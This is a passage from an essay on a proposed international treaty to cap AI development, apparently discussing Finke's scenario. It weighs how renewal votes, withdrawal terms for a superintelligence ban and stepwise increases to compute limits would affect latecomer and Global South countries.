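A decision on renewal would not give latecomers the leverage it gave the have-nots under the nuclear treaty, either. An AI cap mainly restrains the leading states, so letting it expire would free those states first. Latecomers would gain little from threatening to let it expire, unless they feared the dangers less than the leaders did.

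Finke's scenario also assumes that the members are China and the NATO countries, so most of the Global South would have no vote on when to relax the limit. Members could leave on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, and Finke's main example is a country outside the treaty that is about to match the leaders. The fastest large data centre took about four months to build, so the members would have time to stay ahead. A latecomer that stayed outside and caught up could therefore cause the leaders to start racing again.

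Leaving the superintelligence ban would be much harder. A country would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making machines. Other members could still use sabotage or military force if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. In principle these terms would apply equally to all members, but they would be far easier to enforce against Brazil than against the United States or China. A poor country would also risk losing equipment it had bought, or received from a fund, in return for joining.

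Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would suit latecomers better than lifting it all at once. After each tenfold increase, a country at the old limit would need 1.7 years to reach the new one if the size of its training runs quadrupled each year, and 3.3 years if it doubled. Steps at least 3.3 years apart would therefore let the slower country catch up before the next increase, as long as it could still buy the chips. The council could also postpone a step if a new class of models turned out to be dangerous, and the delay would apply to every country.
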